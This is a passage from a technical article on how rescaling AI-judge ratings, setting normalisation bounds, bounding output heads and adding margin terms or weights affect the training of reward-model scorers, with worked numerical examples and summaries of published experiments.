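Rescaling by the scale's own limits avoids problems with outliers, but it does not make two scales interchangeable. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the same responses on thirteen numerical scales, then mapped all the ratings to 0–100. After this mapping, 14.2% of the ratings differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0–5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20.

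Some of the largest shifts came from unusual scales. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the average fell from 97.4 on the 0–5 scale to 88.3 on a scale of 0.3 to 0.7. But on an ordinary scale of 0 to 10, 20% of the ratings also shifted by more than 10 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following, as did 4.8% on a set of mathematics problems. Part of this is probably variation between runs. For a scale of 0.74 to 1.48, Kim and colleagues report large shifts in 28.8% of Arena-Hard ratings in one experiment and 13.8% in another. Before pooling ratings from two scales, a developer should have the judge rate some responses on both.

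A developer can also set the new scale by hand. *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues, 2022) combines three measures of how well a reviewer suits a paper, and their numerical ranges are very different. For each measure, one of the conference's chairs read random reviewer-paper pairs and labelled them excellent (1), good (0.75), usable in a pinch (0.5) or bad (0). The team then fitted a straight line from the measure to these labels and clipped the result to 0–1.

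This gave the unit a meaning, so when the team set a penalty of 0.1 for breaking a rule, they knew they would accept a match up to 0.1 worse to keep the rule. They miscalibrated the scores at first and had to change their first assignment of reviewers as a result. For a preference dataset, a few hundred responses graded by hand could give the unit a meaning in the same way.

### Whole dataset, judge or prompt

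A developer also has to decide which ratings to rescale together. Using one function for the whole dataset keeps the differences between prompts, but it also keeps the differences between generous and strict judges.

Scaling each judge's scores separately removes differences in generosity, but it assumes that all judges saw responses of similar quality. If one judge rated only a strong model's responses and another only a weak model's, subtracting each judge's mean would make the two models look equally good. This method also requires many ratings per judge. If a judge's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean of five of them has a standard error of about 9 points, so the correction may add more error than it removes. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) quote John Langford, a program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalising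 reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". They suggest that too few scores per reviewer can cause such failures.

Scaling each prompt separately removes differences between prompts, some of which simply attract higher ratings. The danger is greatest when all the responses to a prompt are nearly equal. Suppose a judge rates three answers to a cooking question and three to a legal question on a scale of 0 to 100:

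| Answer | Rating | Scale limits | Min–max per prompt | Standardised per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking 1 | 83 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 1.22 |
| Cooking 2 | 82 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| Cooking 3 | 81 | 0.81 | 0.0 | −1.22 |
| Legal 1 | 80 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1.22 |
| Legal 2 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| Legal 3 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.0 | −1.22 |

Per-prompt scaling stretches a two-point difference, which could easily be noise, across the full range. A scorer trained by regression would have to separate the three cooking answers as widely as the legal ones. The worst cooking answer, rated 81, gets a target of 0, while a legal answer rated 80 gets a target of 1. If all three cooking answers had the same rating, both formulas would divide by zero.

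How much per-prompt scaling matters depends on the loss function. Preference pairs from the same prompt already exclude differences between prompts, so scaling removes no further information. With regression, scaling can remove a lot of information. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 judged differences between prompts better than differences within them, so per-prompt scaling would discard the more reliable part of its ratings.

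Scaling scores by prompt is safer with Chakravarty's essays because each set had between 723 and 1,805 essays, enough to estimate a mean and standard deviation well. A preference dataset may have only two or four responses per prompt.

Per-prompt scaling also gives every judge equal weight, even one whose scores barely differ between responses. *DARC* (2026) describes standardising the scores of several reward models within each prompt before combining them, which removes their different units and zero points. But suppose one judge rates three responses 5.01, 5.00 and 4.99, and another rates them 2, 5 and 8. After standardising, the two sets of scores are exact opposites and average to 0 for every response, although the first judge scored the responses almost equally and the second scored the last response much higher than the others.

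### What ratings can add to ranks

Converting ratings to ranks can discard useful information, even when nobody knows how the judges use the scale. Wang and Shah prove this, although many researchers have assumed that only the ranking is useful in that case. In their model, a judge who sees an item of true value x reports f(x), where f is an unknown, strictly increasing function that can differ from judge to judge. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the functions.

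In the simplest case, two judges each rate one of two items, assigned at random. Neither judge has compared the items, so a method that uses only rankings must guess which is better, and is right half the time. Picking the item with the higher rating may do no better. If the true values lie between 0 and 1 and one judge always adds 1, that judge's item always gets the higher rating but is better only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

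A randomised rule is. It picks the higher-rated item with probability

(1 + w(d)) / 2

where d is the difference between the two ratings and w is a strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1, such as w(d) = d / (1 + d).

Suppose the items are worth 0.8 and 0.3. If the generous judge gets the better item, the ratings are 1.8 and 0.3, a difference of 1.5, and the rule picks the better item with probability 0.80. If the generous judge gets the worse item, the better one is rated 0.8 and the worse one 1.3, a difference of only 0.5, and the rule still picks the better item with probability 0.33. On average it is right 57% of the time. The judge's generosity and the true difference in quality add up in the first case and partly cancel in the second, so the higher-rated item is more likely to be the better one when the ratings are far apart.

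Wang and Shah extend the result to more judges and more items. If a random half of the judges rate one item and the rest rate the other, comparing the means or medians is not guaranteed to beat guessing, however many judges there are, but applying the randomised rule to pairs of judges and taking a majority vote is guaranteed to do so. For longer lists, they assume that each judge rates one randomly chosen pair of items and that every true ranking is equally likely. Under these assumptions, a method built on the same rule recovers the exact ranking more often than any method that uses only the judges' rankings.

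These theorems guarantee an advantage only for randomised rules, and the advantage can be tiny, so they do not make raw ratings safe to average or to use as regression targets. If the generous judge added 100 instead of 1, the rule would be right about 50.002% of the time. When the judges do share a scale, choosing the higher-rated item is always right, but the rule picks the better of the two items above only 67% of the time.

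The conditions can also fail in practice. Judges using a scale with few steps give different responses the same rating, so f is no longer strictly increasing. Assignment is often not random, as when each judge rates the outputs of a single model. Wang and Shah limit their claims to careful settings such as peer review, because people who spend only seconds on each item may give ratings that contradict their own rankings. The result is a good reason to store ratings, but having a single judge compare the responses is still a simpler way to guard against unknown scales.

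### Learning from evenly spaced ranks

Ranks can also make a target easier to learn. Pukdee and colleagues compared the original scores of their 16 synthetic items with a second version that kept the order but spaced the scores evenly:

r_rank = −1 + 2 · rank / 16

After rescaling, neighbouring items were always 0.125 apart, whereas some of the original scores nearly coincided. Preference pairs were generated from both the original and the rescaled scores, and the same small network was trained on each set of pairs.

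With few pairs, the network trained on the rank version ordered the items much more accurately. The advantage was greatest among pairs whose original scores were closest, and it shrank as the number of pairs grew. An error of 0.1 in a learned gap can reverse the order of two items 0.02 apart, but not two items 0.125 apart. Once more data has reduced the error to 0.01, the wider spacing no longer helps.

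The experiment favors ranks in two ways. First, the new scores also changed the simulated verdicts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an item with a lead of 0.01 wins 50.2% of comparisons, and one with a lead of 0.125 wins 53.1%, so each verdict on a close pair became more informative. But a developer who converts existing ratings to ranks gets no new evidence about which response is better. If the judge put two nearly equal responses in the wrong order, ranks give that mistake as much weight as any other. Second, the test measured only whether the order was right, so it could not show any harm from losing the original distances.

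### Moving limits and bunched scores

Two training methods from 2026 rescale scores because fixed limits left too little difference between the scores of different responses. Both methods supply rewards for reinforcement learning, but the same problem arises when a developer prepares targets for a scorer.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, trained a language model to write machine-learning programs. Each task had its own measure of success, which the paper rescaled to a reward between 0 and 1. At first, the limits for rescaling came from leaderboards or from the best and worst possible results. These limits could be far wider than the range of scores the model was reaching, so clearly different programs got almost the same reward.

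They replaced them with limits that move during training. The upper limit B is the best score so far on the task. The lower limit W starts from the 16th-best score and then drops by a quarter of the distance between that score and B. The reward for a score s is

reward = clip((s − W) / (B − W), 0, 1)^α

where α is a positive constant and clip moves anything outside 0–1 to the nearer end. Known limits of the task stop the range from becoming too wide.

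Suppose the best program has an accuracy of 0.94 and the 16th-best 0.90. W is then 0.90 − 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.89. With α = 1, accuracies of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 give rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. With fixed limits of 0 and 1, the rewards would be 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94.

With moving limits, the same program receives different rewards at different times. If the best accuracy later rises to 0.98 and the 16th-best to 0.94, a program that once received 1.0 receives 0.2. This does little harm in reinforcement learning that compares programs from the same round. However, a scorer trained on rewards stored over the whole run would be given contradictory targets for the same text, so a developer should store the raw scores and rescale them afterwards with one set of limits. The training curves in *Frontis-MA1* improved after the change, but the researchers had also begun to give the best programs more weight,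 so the curves do not isolate the effect of the moving limits.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, grade a model's answers about images against a list of criteria. When a criterion measures how closely the answer's text matches a reference, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. Because scores can bunch together like this, they rescale each criterion's scores within the group of answers to the same prompt.

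Ordinary min–max scaling would give full marks to the best answer in a group where every answer had failed. To prevent this, they set a pass threshold τ and choose the new limits by comparing the group with it. The lower limit is 0 if the worst answer is below τ, and 0.5 otherwise. The upper limit is 1 if the best answer is above τ, and 0.5 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, three groups come out as follows:

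| Raw scores | Ordinary min–max | With the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 0.91, 0.95, 0.99 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.75, 1 |

Unlike ordinary per-prompt scaling, scaling with the threshold keeps a group of failures below a group of passes. It still stretches trivial differences, so scores of 0.990, 0.991 and 0.992 would also become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This stretching suits a criterion checked by a program, where a small gap in scores can reflect a real difference in the number of mistakes. With an AI judge's ratings, it would mostly amplify noise.

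## What the normalisation bounds do to the training target

In min–max rescaling, the *normalisation bounds* L and U are the raw values that become 0 and 1, and W = U − L is their width. The difference between two rescaled ratings is

(x₁ − x₂) / W

L cancels out of a loss that compares two responses, so only the width can affect such a loss, and the plain pairwise loss doesn't depend on the width either. No published experiment appears to vary only the bounds, so one has to derive most of their effects from the loss formulas.

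### Soft labels

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes two ways to get a soft label: take the share of people who voted for a response, or put two scores through the Bradley–Terry formula. Seven votes out of ten give 0.7 on any scale. With ratings, the soft label is

z = σ((x₁ − x₂) / W)

and the bounds matter a great deal. Ratings of 8 and 6 give these labels:

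| Bounds | Rescaled difference | Soft label | Derivative at equal scores | Largest possible fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw ratings) | 2 | 0.88 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 9 | 0.5 | 0.62 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.22 | 0.56 | −0.06 | 0.006 |
| 0 and 100 | 0.02 | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.00005 |

The loss for a soft label is lowest when the score gap equals the rescaled difference. A scorer could in principle learn the same ranking from any row, with its scores in a different unit, but wide bounds leave very little to learn from. With bounds of 0 and 100, a perfect scorer's loss would be only 0.00005 lower than the 0.693 of a scorer that gives both responses the same score, so the validation loss would hardly distinguish them.

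Skipping the rescaling can cause the opposite problem. If a judge rates two responses 80 and 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, the raw difference of 20 gives a soft label within about two billionths of 1, which is effectively a hard label. If the ratings are first mapped to 0–1, the label is 0.55.

A multiplier k inside the logistic function removes the effect of the bounds:

z = σ(k · (x₁ − x₂) / W)

Setting k = W restores the label from the raw ratings. The label depends only on the ratio k / W, so a developer has to choose k and W together. Many papers use a *temperature* T = 1/k instead of k. Changing the temperature is the same as rescaling every difference, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) point out.

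No value of k suits every task. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) used a multiplier of 0.5 for tasks with a robot hand, 10 for balancing a pole on a cart, and 3 for its other tasks, presumably because the rewards differed in size.

A developer can set k by deciding how strong a preference a given difference in ratings should represent. Suppose people prefer the higher-rated response in 75% of comparisons when the ratings differ by 2. The log-odds are log 3, or 1.10, so k must be 0.55 × W. This gives 2.2 for bounds of 5 and 9, 4.9 for bounds of 1 and 10, and 55 for bounds of 0 and 100. The soft label is 0.75 in all three cases. With human comparisons for a few hundred rated pairs, the developer can estimate k directly by logistic regression of the verdicts on the rescaled differences. The regression can also help check whether one k fits the whole scale, since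 a step from 9 to 10 may mean more than a step from 5 to 6.

With graded comparisons, a developer can set the probability for each grade directly, as in Liu and colleagues' ordinal feedback. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades of preference. These probabilities are evenly spaced, but they correspond to unevenly spaced score gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The paper objects that such numbers are arbitrary because they are not derived from a model of how people choose a grade.

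Two simulations come close to testing the scale by itself, but both changed the simulated verdicts along with the scale, which rescaling stored ratings does not do. *Repairing Reward Functions* tested a method for correcting faulty reward functions in a small grid world. The method did as well with a temperature of 1.1 as with 1, but worse when the temperature doubled. Pukdee and colleagues varied the true gaps in one of their connectivity experiments by multiplying all the scores by a constant.

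### Heads that limit the scores

Bounds can also apply to the scorer's output. The standard Bradley–Terry design that Lambert describes leaves scores unbounded. A sigmoid head keeps them between 0 and 1, and a tanh head keeps them between −1 and 1. The largest possible score gap is then the width of the range, and the largest preference probability the scorer can express is σ(width). With hard labels, this also sets a floor under the loss:

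| Score range | Largest probability | Lowest possible loss | Derivative at the largest gap | Probability between neighbours, five even levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | −0.27 | 0.56 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.127 | −0.12 | 0.62 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | −0.00005 | 0.92 |

A developer who sees the loss level off just above 0.31 might blame the labels, when the head cannot go any lower.

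A narrow range drives scores to its ends because the loss derivative stays large throughout it. For an unbounded scorer, the derivative on a correctly ordered pair shrinks towards zero as the gap widens. With scores between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 1, and even there the derivative is more than half as large as at equal scores. If judges preferred a response only 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41 would fit and training would settle there. A single hard label sets the target probability to 1, so the scores keep moving apart until the head saturates or gradients from other pairs offset the movement.

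The last column assumes five quality levels spread evenly over the range. With bounds of 0 and 1, neighbouring levels are 0.25 apart, so the scorer predicts a 56% chance that judges prefer the better response, even if they prefer it every time.

Even spacing is itself optimistic. Suppose a judge who never errs ranks five responses A to E, and a developer trains on all ten pairs, treating the scores as free numbers between 0 and 1. B beats C, D and E and loses only to A. When A and B both score 1, C scores 0.5, and D and E score 0, B's three wins push it up with a combined strength of 0.38 + 0.27 + 0.27 = 0.92, while its loss to A pushes it down with a strength of only 0.50. B therefore stays at the top, and D stays at the bottom for the mirror-image reason. The lowest loss is at exactly these scores:

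A = 1, B = 1, C = 0.5, D = 0, E = 0

The scorer gives the best and second-best responses the same score, although every label was correct. The tie remains until the range is slightly wider than 2, so it also occurs with scores between −1 and 1. Between −5 and 5, the best-fitting scores are about 5, 2.55, 0, −2.55 and −5. Training only on neighbouring pairs would give even spacing on any of these ranges. Shared weights would blur the result in a real scorer, but pressure towards ties at the top is still a problem when the scorer is meant to pick the best of several responses.

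The multiplier k also solves this problem. If the loss uses σ(k · gap) with k = 10, scores between 0 and 1 behave like scores between −5 and 5, but the finished scores still lie between 0 and 1. To express a 99% preference, k times the width of the score range must be at least 4.6. To express a 90% preference between adjacent levels on a scale of five evenly spaced levels, this product must be at least 8.8.

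Training still pushes scores towards the ends of the scale when the loss has no floor above 0. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the scorer gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The preference probability is the chance that a rating drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. It can reach 1, so the loss can reach 0. Moving some of the chosen response's probability from rating j to j + 1 raises the preference probability in proportion to the chance that the rejected response has rating j. This shift never lowers the preference probability, so training pushes chosen responses towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom.

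The paper counters this with labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", each tied to its own range of the scale. Scores still move towards the ends of their range, but a rating then reflects quality as well as order. Anchoring the scale this way had little effect on accuracy, changing the average on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size.

A developer can instead train an unbounded scorer and apply the sigmoid afterwards. *Remedy* (2025), a scorer for machine translations, gave most translations in one test a raw score between 4 and 6, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. Raw scores of 4.09 and 5.00 became 0.984 and 0.993. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 1.8 before applying the sigmoid gave 0.907 and 0.941. The order is the same either way, but with the temperature, another scorer trained on these values by regression would have to learn a difference almost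 four times as large.

### Why theory favours a narrow range

A wide range avoids loss floors and ties, but the theoretical guarantees get worse as it grows. Pukdee and colleagues assume that all scores lie between −B and B, so no gap exceeds 2B. Their bound on the average squared error of the learned gaps contains the factor 1 / c, where

c = σ(2B) · (1 − σ(2B))

The constant c is the factor p(1 − p), which makes large gaps hard to measure, evaluated at the widest allowed gap. The pairwise loss curves least there. If the learned gap for a pair is off by e, the expected loss rises by at least (c/2) · e². In the proof, enough data brings the loss close to its minimum, and dividing the excess loss by c then limits the error in the gaps.

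The factor 1 / c is 5.1 for a range of width 1, 9.5 for width 2 and about 22,000 for width 10. In wide ranges, each extra unit of width multiplies the factor by almost e, or about 2.7.

This is a worst case because it assumes any pair's gap could be the largest allowed. If most pairs in the data are close in reward, the loss curves more strongly for those pairs than in the worst case. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges should compare responses with fairly similar rewards.

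The formula is also a poor reason to restrict scores to a narrow range. If the true gaps don't fit in that range, the scorer can't reproduce them with any amount of data, and the general version of the bound has extra terms for the mismatch. The error is also measured in score units, so dividing every score by 10 divides the squared error by 100 without correcting the order of any pair.

### When regression simply rescales

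With squared error and a linear head, the bounds often make no difference beyond the unit. Suppose the weights w and constant b fit the raw ratings y best. After rescaling, the sum of squared errors is

Σ (w′ · h + b′ − (y − L)/W)² = (1/W²) · Σ (W w′ · h + W b′ + L − y)²

The sum on the right is the original problem with Ww′ in place of w and Wb′ + L in place of b. Its minimum is therefore at

w′ = w / W and b′ = (b − L) / W

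Normalisation rescales every prediction but does not change the ranking or correlations. With bounds of 1 and 10, a response's score of 7 becomes 0.67.

Normalisation divides the loss by W², so a loss that looks small on the 0–1 scale can correspond to a large error on the raw scale. With these bounds, a mean squared error of 0.02 on the 0–1 scale equals 1.62 on the raw scale, a typical error of about 1.3 points.

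Ridge regression adds a penalty α‖w′‖² to keep the weights small. This equals α‖Ww′‖² / W², so rescaling shrinks the penalty by the same factor as the squared errors, and the same α gives the same solution, rescaled. This holds only if the penalty excludes the constant b, as it does in most software. The lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights, so its penalty shrinks only by W, and the same α acts W times as strongly after rescaling. With bounds of 0 and 100, an α that suited the raw ratings could set every weight to zero.

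### What breaks the equivalence

A sigmoid head can only approach 0 and 1, so the highest and lowest ratings become targets it never quite reaches. It also learns slowly from confident mistakes. If s is the score and y the target, the derivative with respect to the head's input is

2(s − y) · s(1 − s)

When a scorer with a sigmoid output is trained on squared error, the gradient with respect to the sigmoid's input is 2(s − t)s(1 − s), where s is the score and t is the target. For a target of 0, this is 0.25 when the score is 0.5 but only 0.02 when the score is 0.99, so the larger error gets the weaker correction. Mapping the ratings to 0.1–0.9 keeps the targets away from the flat ends of the sigmoid, though it does not help a scorer whose outputs start there.

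The bounds also affect how many steps training takes at a given learning rate. Plain gradient descent on a linear head preserves the equivalence if the developer also rescales the starting weights, but training usually starts near zero whatever the bounds are. If ratings average 75, the constant b must then move from 0 to 75 on the raw scale, but only from 0 to 0.75 after mapping 0–100 to 0–1. Adam, the most common kind of optimiser, takes steps roughly the size of the learning rate, however large the gradient is. At a learning rate of 0.001, b therefore needs about 75,000 steps on the raw scale and 750 on the 0–1 scale. Setting b to the average target before training avoids the problem.

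Wang and colleagues took a scorer trained on comparisons, whose scores ran from about −35 to 5, and trained it further by regression on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. A score of −35 against a target of 4 has a squared error of 1,521. The resulting model scored 92.2% on RewardBench, below the 93.0% from regression alone, and they attribute the lower score to the very large initial losses. They did not test this explanation by shifting and rescaling the scores before the regression. Training in the opposite order worked well, since the pairwise loss does not depend on the scores' overall level.

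The effect of gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, also depends on the unit. For a response vector of length 1, an error of 20 points on a 0–100 scale gives a gradient of length 40. A limit of 1 would shorten it to 1, the same length as the gradient for an error of half a point. On the 0–1 scale, the same two errors give gradients of length 0.4 and 0.01, and the limit changes neither.

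When a developer adds losses together, the normalisation bounds change the balance between them. Chakravarty's essay scorer, for example, combined squared error with a pairwise loss. Mapping ratings from 1–10 to 0–1 makes the squared error 81 times smaller, while a pairwise loss with hard labels doesn't depend on the rating scale. A mix that gave both losses equal weight on raw ratings would become almost purely pairwise after the mapping.

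Low numerical precision can merge nearby scores. The bfloat16 format, common in training, keeps about eight significant binary digits. Between 64 and 128 it can represent only multiples of 0.5, so scores of 80.0 and 80.2 become the same number. Dividing by 100 hardly helps, because the steps near 0.8 are about 0.004, or 0.4 raw points. Subtracting the average before dividing helps far more, because it moves typical scores closer to zero, where the steps are smaller. Near 0.02, for example, they are about 0.0001.

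### One extreme score

Observed bounds are especially risky when the targets come from another reward model, because its scores have no natural limits. On RewardBench, the best scorer that Wang and colleagues trained gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7. If a developer maps this range to 0–1 to train a smaller scorer, a gap of 2.2, which stood for odds of 9 to 1, becomes 0.06. Without a multiplier, the soft label for that pair is then 0.515 instead of 0.9.

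If most responses scored above −10, their targets would all fall in the top 35% of the rescaled range. Clipping scores at −10 would put the targets of two responses whose scores differ by 2.2 0.17 apart instead of 0.06, but responses that scored −12 and −30 would both get a target of 0.

When clipping gives two bad responses the same score, regression loses a distinction that may not matter much. With soft labels, clipping does harm because the label becomes 0.5 and training pulls the two scores together, whereas the original scores would have given a label of almost 1. Clipping also shrinks the gap when only one score is beyond the limit. Scores of −12 and −8 differ by 4 raw points, but by only 2 after clipping at −10. It is safer to compute soft labels from the unclipped scores and limit the labels themselves, for instance to between 0.02 and 0.98.

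### Margin terms and weights

Graded comparisons raise the same question of units. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) objects that the plain pairwise loss treats all pairs alike, however much the responses differ in quality. Two simple changes use the strength of the preference. A *margin term* m goes inside the logistic function:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

A weight a multiplies the whole loss:

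loss = −a · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The margin loss comes from the training of Llama 2, and Wang and colleagues proposed the weighted loss. They assigned 1, 2 and 3 to "slightly better", "better" and "much better", and used these values as both margins and weights.

Only the margin depends on score units, because the loss subtracts it from a score gap. With a margin of 3, the loss pushes apart two scores that already differ by 3 (odds of 20 to 1) as strongly as it would push apart equal scores without a margin. If the head keeps scores between 0 and 1, no pair can reach that gap, and the loss on a "much better" pair with this margin never falls below 2.13. Normalisation can also make the margin too small. If a developer sets it to the difference between ratings of 8 and 6, it is 2 on the raw scale but 0.22 after normalisation with bounds of 1 and 10.

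A pair's weight has no units, so a weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times, whatever the score scale. The ratios between weights matter most, because doubling every weight is similar to raising the learning rate, and Adam largely cancels that effect.

For a "much better" pair, with m = 3 or a = 3, the two changes compare as follows:

| Score gap | Loss: plain | Loss: margin | Loss: weighted | Derivative: plain | Derivative: margin | Derivative: weighted |
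|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 | −0.95 | −1.00 | −2.86 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 | −0.73 | −0.98 | −2.19 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 | −0.27 | −0.88 | −0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.14 |

Training follows the derivative of the loss, and at a gap of 1 the derivatives for the margin term and weighting are almost equal. The loss of 2.13 at that gap, which Wang and colleagues cite, is therefore weak evidence for their argument that the margin term penalises correct predictions too heavily. The two methods differ more at the extremes. Weighting's derivative is nearly three times as large on a badly misordered pair, while the margin term keeps widening gaps that are already large.

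Adding a margin or weighting verdicts by strength makes it harder to read score gaps as log-odds. Suppose judges prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons. The plain loss is minimised at a score gap of 1.10. With a margin of 1 on every verdict, the minimum moves to about 1.78, which would correspond to an 86% preference under the plain loss. Weighting has no effect on the gap if all verdicts are equally strong. But if everyone who prefers A says "much better" and everyone who prefers B says "slightly better", weights of 3 and 1 raise the preference implied by the gap from 75% to 90%.

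### The evidence for weighting

Wang and colleagues compared the three losses in 2024, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the HelpSteer2-Preference pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Starting point | Plain | Margin term | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 91.5% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Scorer trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

Weighting came first both times, but its lead was small and varied by category. When training started from the language model, weighting did best on hard chat questions (83.5%, against 80.3% for the plain loss), the plain loss did best on reasoning, and the margin term did best on safety. For each model, the team tried three learning rates and reported the checkpoint with the highest RewardBench score, so part of the 1.2-point lead may come from selection. They also tried only one set of margins. Since a margin depends on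 score units, values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 might have done better or worse. When they trained policies by DPO with the same three losses, the policies scored 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% on Arena-Hard, which is far too close to tell them apart.

A year later, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, adopted the weighted loss for a dataset of over 40,000 pairs. They cited the earlier result and did not repeat the comparison, so the evidence for weighting still comes largely from RewardBench. The team has since abandoned that benchmark, which they call unfit for testing recent reward models, partly because the correct and incorrect answers to its mathematics questions are formatted differently.

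Developers can't learn the margins from the data using the margin loss, because lowering the margin m always lowers the loss, so training would push m down without limit. *Beyond Binary Preferences* instead proposes ordinal regression, a standard statistical method that models the probability of each grade. These probabilities must add up to 1, so making one grade more likely makes the others less likely, and training can find the boundaries between grades. The boundaries are still in score units, but they adjust to the scale of the scores.

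Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the unit vary between prompts. A small network estimates a scale q for each prompt, which is larger where preferences seem noisier. The margin can enter the logistic function in two places:

(gap − m) / q or gap / q − m

With m = 1 and q = 2, the left formula requires a gap of 1 and the right formula requires a gap of 2. A given number is in reward units in one formula and in units of noise in the other.

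They tested both by training policies with DPO on HelpSteer3 data. A reward model judged how often each policy beat ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, counting ties as half a win:

| Method | 1-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin, no scale | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Margin in reward units | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Margin in noise units | 56.9% | 53.3% |

Each figure has a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points, so the test does not settle which unit is better. A version that also divided each response's implicit reward by its length did best, with a win rate of 65.3% for the larger model. Without the learned scale, it won 56.6%. These results come from a single random seed. They also concern policies, so a separate scorer might not benefit in the same way.

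Khorasani and colleagues also prove when known margins can fix the scale of the scores. Without margins, multiplying all gaps and q by the same number leaves the values inside the logistic function unchanged. Suppose we know these values for A over B, B over C and A over C, using the formula with the margin in reward units. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, offsets of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce all three, so changes in the scores can absorb the margins and q remains undetermined. If the margins are 1, 1 and 1, no offsets can reproduce them. Adding the values for A over B and B over C and subtracting the value for A over C then cancels the scores and leaves −1/q, which determines q. A single pair can never determine the scale, and most prompts in their data had only one, so they estimated q with one network shared across all prompts.

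## What a small scorer learns from these targets

The smallest scorers are linear heads or two-layer networks trained on frozen embeddings. The next largest are language models with fewer than about 3 billion parameters, where training updates every weight. Llama 3.1 8B turns a response into a vector of 4,096 numbers, so a linear head on it has 4,097 parameters, while training all of Gemma 2B updates about 2.5 billion.

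### What each kind can represent

A linear head's score gap is w · (h_chosen − h_rejected), so training it on preference pairs is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between embeddings, as Sun and colleagues point out. The head weighs each feature separately, so it cannot make the effect of one feature depend on another. Suppose an embedding had only two features, one equal to 1 if the request is harmful and the other equal to 1 if the response is a refusal. Judges prefer refusals when the request is harmful and real answers when it is not. Both responses in a pair are to the same request, so the first feature cancels. The score gap between refusing and answering is then just the weight on refusals, which would have to be positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones.

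A two-layer network can learn to prefer refusals for harmful requests and answers for harmless ones. One hidden unit computes u = max(0, harmful + refusal − 1), which is 1 only when the response refuses a harmful request, and the score is 2u − refusal. Refusing then scores 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, while answering always scores 0. A real embedding may already have a feature for unnecessary refusals, in which case a linear head is enough. But if the frozen model gives the same vector to two responses, such as programs that differ by one variable name, any head will give them the same score. Training the whole model can make the two vectors different.

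A linear head can still memorise its training data. If it has 4,096 weights and at most 4,096 training pairs, and the pairs' difference vectors are linearly independent, some setting of the weights puts every pair in the recorded order, even if the labels are random. A developer with a few thousand pairs therefore needs a penalty on the weights and a test set of separate prompts.

### How the distance between two responses affects learning

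Write d for the difference between the two vectors and g = w · d for the score gap. The gradient for w, (σ(g) − 1) · d, then has length

(1 − σ(g)) · ‖d‖

The first factor is the prediction error and the second is the distance between the two representations. A step with learning rate η changes w by η(1 − σ(g)) · d, so it changes the pair's own score gap by

η(1 − σ(g)) · ‖d‖²

The effect of a training step on the gap therefore grows with the square of the distance between the two vectors. Suppose a scorer misranks two pairs, each with a gap of −0.5 and an error of 0.62. The vectors are 10 apart in the first pair and 1 apart in the second. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step raises the first gap by 0.62, to 0.12, which corrects the order. The second gap rises by only 0.006.

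When training changes the whole model, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound of the same form:

gradient length ≤ (1 − σ(g)) · k · ‖d‖

The constant k depends on the head's weights and on the assumption that a change to the model's parameters moves nearby vectors in nearly the same way. An upper bound doesn't guarantee that distant pairs get large updates, so they also measured the gradients. Among RewardBench pairs with nearly equal score gaps, the gradient still grew with distance. The correlation between distance and the full gradient of the score gap was 0.93 for Gemma 2B, and for Llama 3.2 3B it rose from 0.68 at the start to 0.93 after some training.

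Weak updates on close pairs are mainly a problem when training stops after a single pass, before the scorer has corrected its mistakes on those pairs. On a frozen embedding, a developer can instead run logistic regression until it converges, and the step sizes then don't affect the result.

### Correcting for distance

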